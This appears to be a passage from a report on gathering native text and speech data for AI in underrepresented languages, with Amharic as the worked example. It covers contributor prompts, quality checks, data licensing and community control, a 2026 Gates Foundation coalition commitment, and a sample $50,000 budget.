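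These tasks suit the speech and translation tools that the government wants, but they produce little native text. People who read a text aloud contribute their pronunciation, but the wording is someone else's. A transcript is native text only if the speaker was talking freely. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has also asked citizens for texts, which would help if they write them themselves.

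Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, started with an audience that already trusted it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded 310 hours of speech with matching text for the broadcaster in ten days. They read phrases aloud, so this too was mainly data for speech recognition.

For some languages, the main limit on collecting new data is the number of living speakers. DAILP's *Final Report of Findings* (2025), from a digital archive of Indigenous languages, opens with the death in November 2023 of a much-loved first-language Cherokee speaker who had worked with tribal language programmes until then. In a related project, Eastern Cherokee speakers translate and annotate their community's historical documents. Translation into English does less harm here because Cherokee writers chose the subjects and the Cherokee originals remain available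 for training.

Rules about who can contribute can be too loose or too strict. The Greenlandic Wikipedia accepted articles from people who did not know Greenlandic, while Crossmodal-3600 accepted only captioners who could read English. A short conversation with another speaker of the language is a better entry test than an English form, and it admits people who speak the language well but seldom write it.

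### Asking without an English frame

A translated question carries an English speaker's assumptions even if the answer is in perfect Amharic. For example, "What do you eat for breakfast at weekends?" assumes that people eat differently at weekends. Many Ethiopian Orthodox Christians avoid animal products on Wednesdays and Fridays, so what they eat depends more on whether it is a fasting day. A contributor who answers the question as asked will describe a Saturday breakfast and leave out fasting.

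A photograph limits what contributors write in the same way. A contributor who sees an American kitchen has to find Amharic words for a dishwasher and a coffee machine, and has no reason to write "jebena", the word for a traditional clay coffee pot. Even sample captions in English can limit what contributors write, as with Crossmodal-3600.

A builder who wants Amharic captions could work as follows:

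1. An Amharic speaker writes the instructions in Amharic, with several native sample captions of different lengths.
2. Contributors take photographs at random times over a week, and a few more of things they think worth showing.
3. They describe each photograph aloud, in Amharic, to someone who can't see it.
4. Another speaker transcribes the description and removes only false starts and repetitions.

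The random times matter because people who choose every subject themselves may send mostly weddings, festivals and traditional dress, which would teach a model a stereotype. Photographs taken at random times will also show ordinary scenes, such as bus queues and office desks.

People who rarely write can contribute by speaking, and a listener gives them a reason to explain things. Google's WAXAL project, which openly released African speech data in early 2026, had people describe pictures aloud in their own languages. For Amharic data, the listener should also speak Amharic, because a contributor talking to a foreigner may say "coffee" instead of "abol", the first round of the Ethiopian coffee ceremony.

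Kamath and colleagues found that even with open instructions, people leave out what they take for granted unless someone asks for it. If blind people will use the captions, the instructions should ask where things are.

To collect text, the builder can give contributors prompts that specify a reader and a purpose, such as "Explain to a cousin who grew up abroad how to behave at a funeral." This kind of prompt draws on Ethiopian life and lets the writer decide what to say. Speakers should also write the prompts and discard any that sound like a school exercise.

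### Checking the contributions

Paying for each item rewards speed, and the fastest way to produce Amharic sentences is to paste in machine translations. The builder can compare a contributor's text with the output of common translation systems, look for long passages that appear within a second, and have another speaker read a sample. If a share b of someone's items is bad, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none of them is about

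(1 − b)^n

If 10% of a contributor's items are bad, there is a 12% chance that a sample of 20 contains no bad items, but only a 4% chance with a sample of 30. Reading 30 captions at 15 seconds each takes less than eight minutes.

Checkers also disagree, as the Czech annotators for HPLT 3.0 did. A builder who had hired only one of them would have discarded either a third of the corpus or almost none of it. At least two people should judge the same set of items and discuss their disagreements before they work separately. They should also agree in advance that a dialect word is not an error. Otherwise, a checker from the capital may remove the regional language that the builder paid to collect.

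Another way to check a caption is to ask a speaker who has not seen the photograph to read the caption and pick the right picture from four similar ones. If several people fail, the caption is too vague or describes something else. A caption can pass this check and still sound unnatural, so someone still has to read it.

### Open data and community control

Builders should agree with contributors on who owns the data before recording starts, because they may not be able to find hundreds of people again to ask permission for a new use. The main choice is between an open licence, which lets anyone use the data, and one that leaves the community some control.

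The practical case for open data is strong. A student in Addis Ababa can download an open corpus in an afternoon but may have no way to negotiate for a closed one. If several companies use an open corpus, more products will support the language. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Data for Public Interest AI* recommends funding more open training data, partly to close language gaps.

The main objection is that the companies with the most computers can profit most from free data, while the speakers may have to pay for the resulting product. In *Reframing Impact*, Chair (2026) recalls that people laughed at early proposals for AI in African languages because the continent still lacked internet access. Now that linguistic diversity has become a popular cause, she advises asking where the money comes from and calls for safeguards and governance.

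Some communities want the right to refuse access to their data as well as a share of the proceeds. They may consider certain songs or stories unsuitable for strangers, whatever the price. Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence, whose Māori name refers to guardianship, defines the broadcaster as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Te Hiku gives access to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within what contributors consented to and pass the benefits back to Māori people. This protects the community, but every developer has to request access, and Te Hiku has to spend time judging the requests.

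Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African data. It tries to keep data open while giving communities something in return. Users in Africa and other developing countries get broadly free access, while users elsewhere have to agree on terms for giving back money or another benefit.

No licence fully solves the problem. A company can train on data without admitting it, and few communities can afford a lawsuit abroad. Some countries' copyright laws also permit some kinds of AI training without the owner's permission. A user's location is an imperfect guide to wealth, since a rich company can open an office in Nairobi. It can also be unclear who may sign on behalf of a language's speakers when there are millions of them in several countries.

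Data workers can keep earning from their work after collection, even without a restrictive public licence. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays data workers at least $5 an hour and passes on further proceeds when it resells the data they made. Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, lets communities upload datasets on their own terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025) also aims to combine data sharing with community stewardship.

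For an Amharic caption set, a reasonable compromise would be to publish ordinary photographs and captions openly and keep sensitive material under community control. People who appear in the photographs also need to consent, because a contributor who describes a coffee ceremony cannot give permission for the guests.

### Publishing

Publication is hard to reverse. Withdrawing a dataset, as LAION did, does not delete the copies others have made or change models already trained on it. Contributors should hear this in plain language before they agree, along with the deadline for withdrawing a recording.

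The builder should record the source of each item's request, picture and wording, and keep the test questions out of the public training set. Publishing a contact address also helps, because speakers will find mistakes that the checkers missed.

The terms of existing projects differ widely:

| Project | Languages | Amount of speech | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | 18, in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | 9,000 hours | Anyone, under open-access terms |
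| Te Hiku Media | Māori | 310 hours from its ten-day campaign | Organisations that accept its conditions |
| Togo's programme | 3 in the pilot, 50 planned | At least 2,500 hours planned | The platform and models are to be open source, but the announcements name no licence for the recordings |

BBC News reported in 2025 that a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant paid for African Next Voices, which comes to about $244 per recorded hour. At that rate, recording the speech in Togo's plan would cost about $610,000. allAfrica's *L'IA au service des langues locales* (2026) reports the plan's targets and $40,000 in prizes for developers who build models with the data, but gives no budget for the collection.

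Togo's 6,000 sentence pairs per language are enough to test a translation system and perhaps to improve one. At 15 words per sentence, they contain 90,000 words, about a ninth of the training data for the smallest *Goldfish* models. Senegal already has more speech per language than Togo plans to collect. Its Kiriku Voice project has collected and annotated over 210 hours of speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, an average of about 70 hours per language, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026).

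### The commitment of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a joint commitment with 60 initial signatories. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as the African research network Masakhane, the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, Karya and CODI. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

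The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, lists four areas of work: open data infrastructure, tests that track progress, working tools, and safe use that respects privacy, consent and data sovereignty. It also calls for returning value to communities through local ownership and research.

The commitment is a statement of intent. It does not require any signatory to pay a certain sum, collect a certain number of hours or support a particular language, and it sets no penalty for missing the goal. It asks partners to open "non-proprietary" data, so companies can keep their own data closed. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the coalition's structure and governance will be worked out over the following year. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track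 what each signatory has promised and that the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill gaps. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming a week earlier, but that money is not set aside for language data.

The signatories also have yet to say how accurate a tool has to be, so a person could count as "using" a chatbot that misunderstands every fifth question. Because the goal is measured in people rather than languages, the coalition could come close to it mostly through a few dozen large languages, while thousands of small ones remained without any support. The 28 languages in Joshi and colleagues' class 3, such as Indonesian and Hebrew, have 1.1 billion speakers, about a third of the target if all 28 count as underrepresented.

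The commitment may still be useful, because it brings data collectors together with the companies that train the largest models. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, acknowledged at the launch that the company's products lag in many African languages. If the coalition publishes results by language and signatory, outsiders will be able to see what each signatory has done.

### What $50,000 can buy

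Suppose a small organisation has $50,000 for Amharic data. If it reserves $15,000 for recruitment, training, software and coordination, the remaining $35,000 pays for 3,500 hours of speakers' time at $10 an hour, twice Karya's minimum.

If a caption takes one minute to write and 15 seconds to check, as in the earlier comparison with translation, each costs about 21 cents. The full $35,000 would buy 168,000 native captions, or as many sentences of similar length. It would also buy machine translations of about 35 million captions, so the builder should use speakers' time for what translation cannot supply. The times in this plan are estimates, and a trial with a few contributors would quickly correct them.

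| Order | Task | Amount | Minutes each | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test items that speakers write or correct | 1,900 | 12 | 380 | $3,800 |
| 2 | Requests with full answers | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Local photographs with captions | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | Sentences of everyday text | 54,000 | 1.25 | 1,120 | $11,200 |

The tests come first because without them the builder can't tell whether the other purchases helped. They also cost little, and several developers can use them. Requests and answers come next, since a few hundred native examples were enough to make a difference in Russian. The photographs take longer to collect than captions alone because contributors have to shoot them and get permission from the people in them.

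Everyday text comes last because $11,200 buys only about 650,000 words, while FineWeb2 already has 240 million words of Amharic. The new text should therefore be the kinds that web pages lack, such as messages between friends, arguments over prices and explanations to children. A builder who doesn't need image tools could spend the third item's money on requests and answers instead.

The order changes for a language with almost no text and few remaining speakers. If those speakers want a record, the builder should record the oldest of them first, because the other tasks can wait. At the African Next Voices rate, $50,000 would pay for about 205 hours. People speaking at 120 words a minute would produce about 1.5 million words in that time, nearly twice the English equivalent of the smallest *Goldfish* corpus. A small project in a remote place will probably pay more per hour than one that records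 thousands of hours, and may have to leave some recordings untranscribed at first. Transcription can continue later if enough people still understand the language, so part of the money should go to teaching younger members of the community to transcribe.
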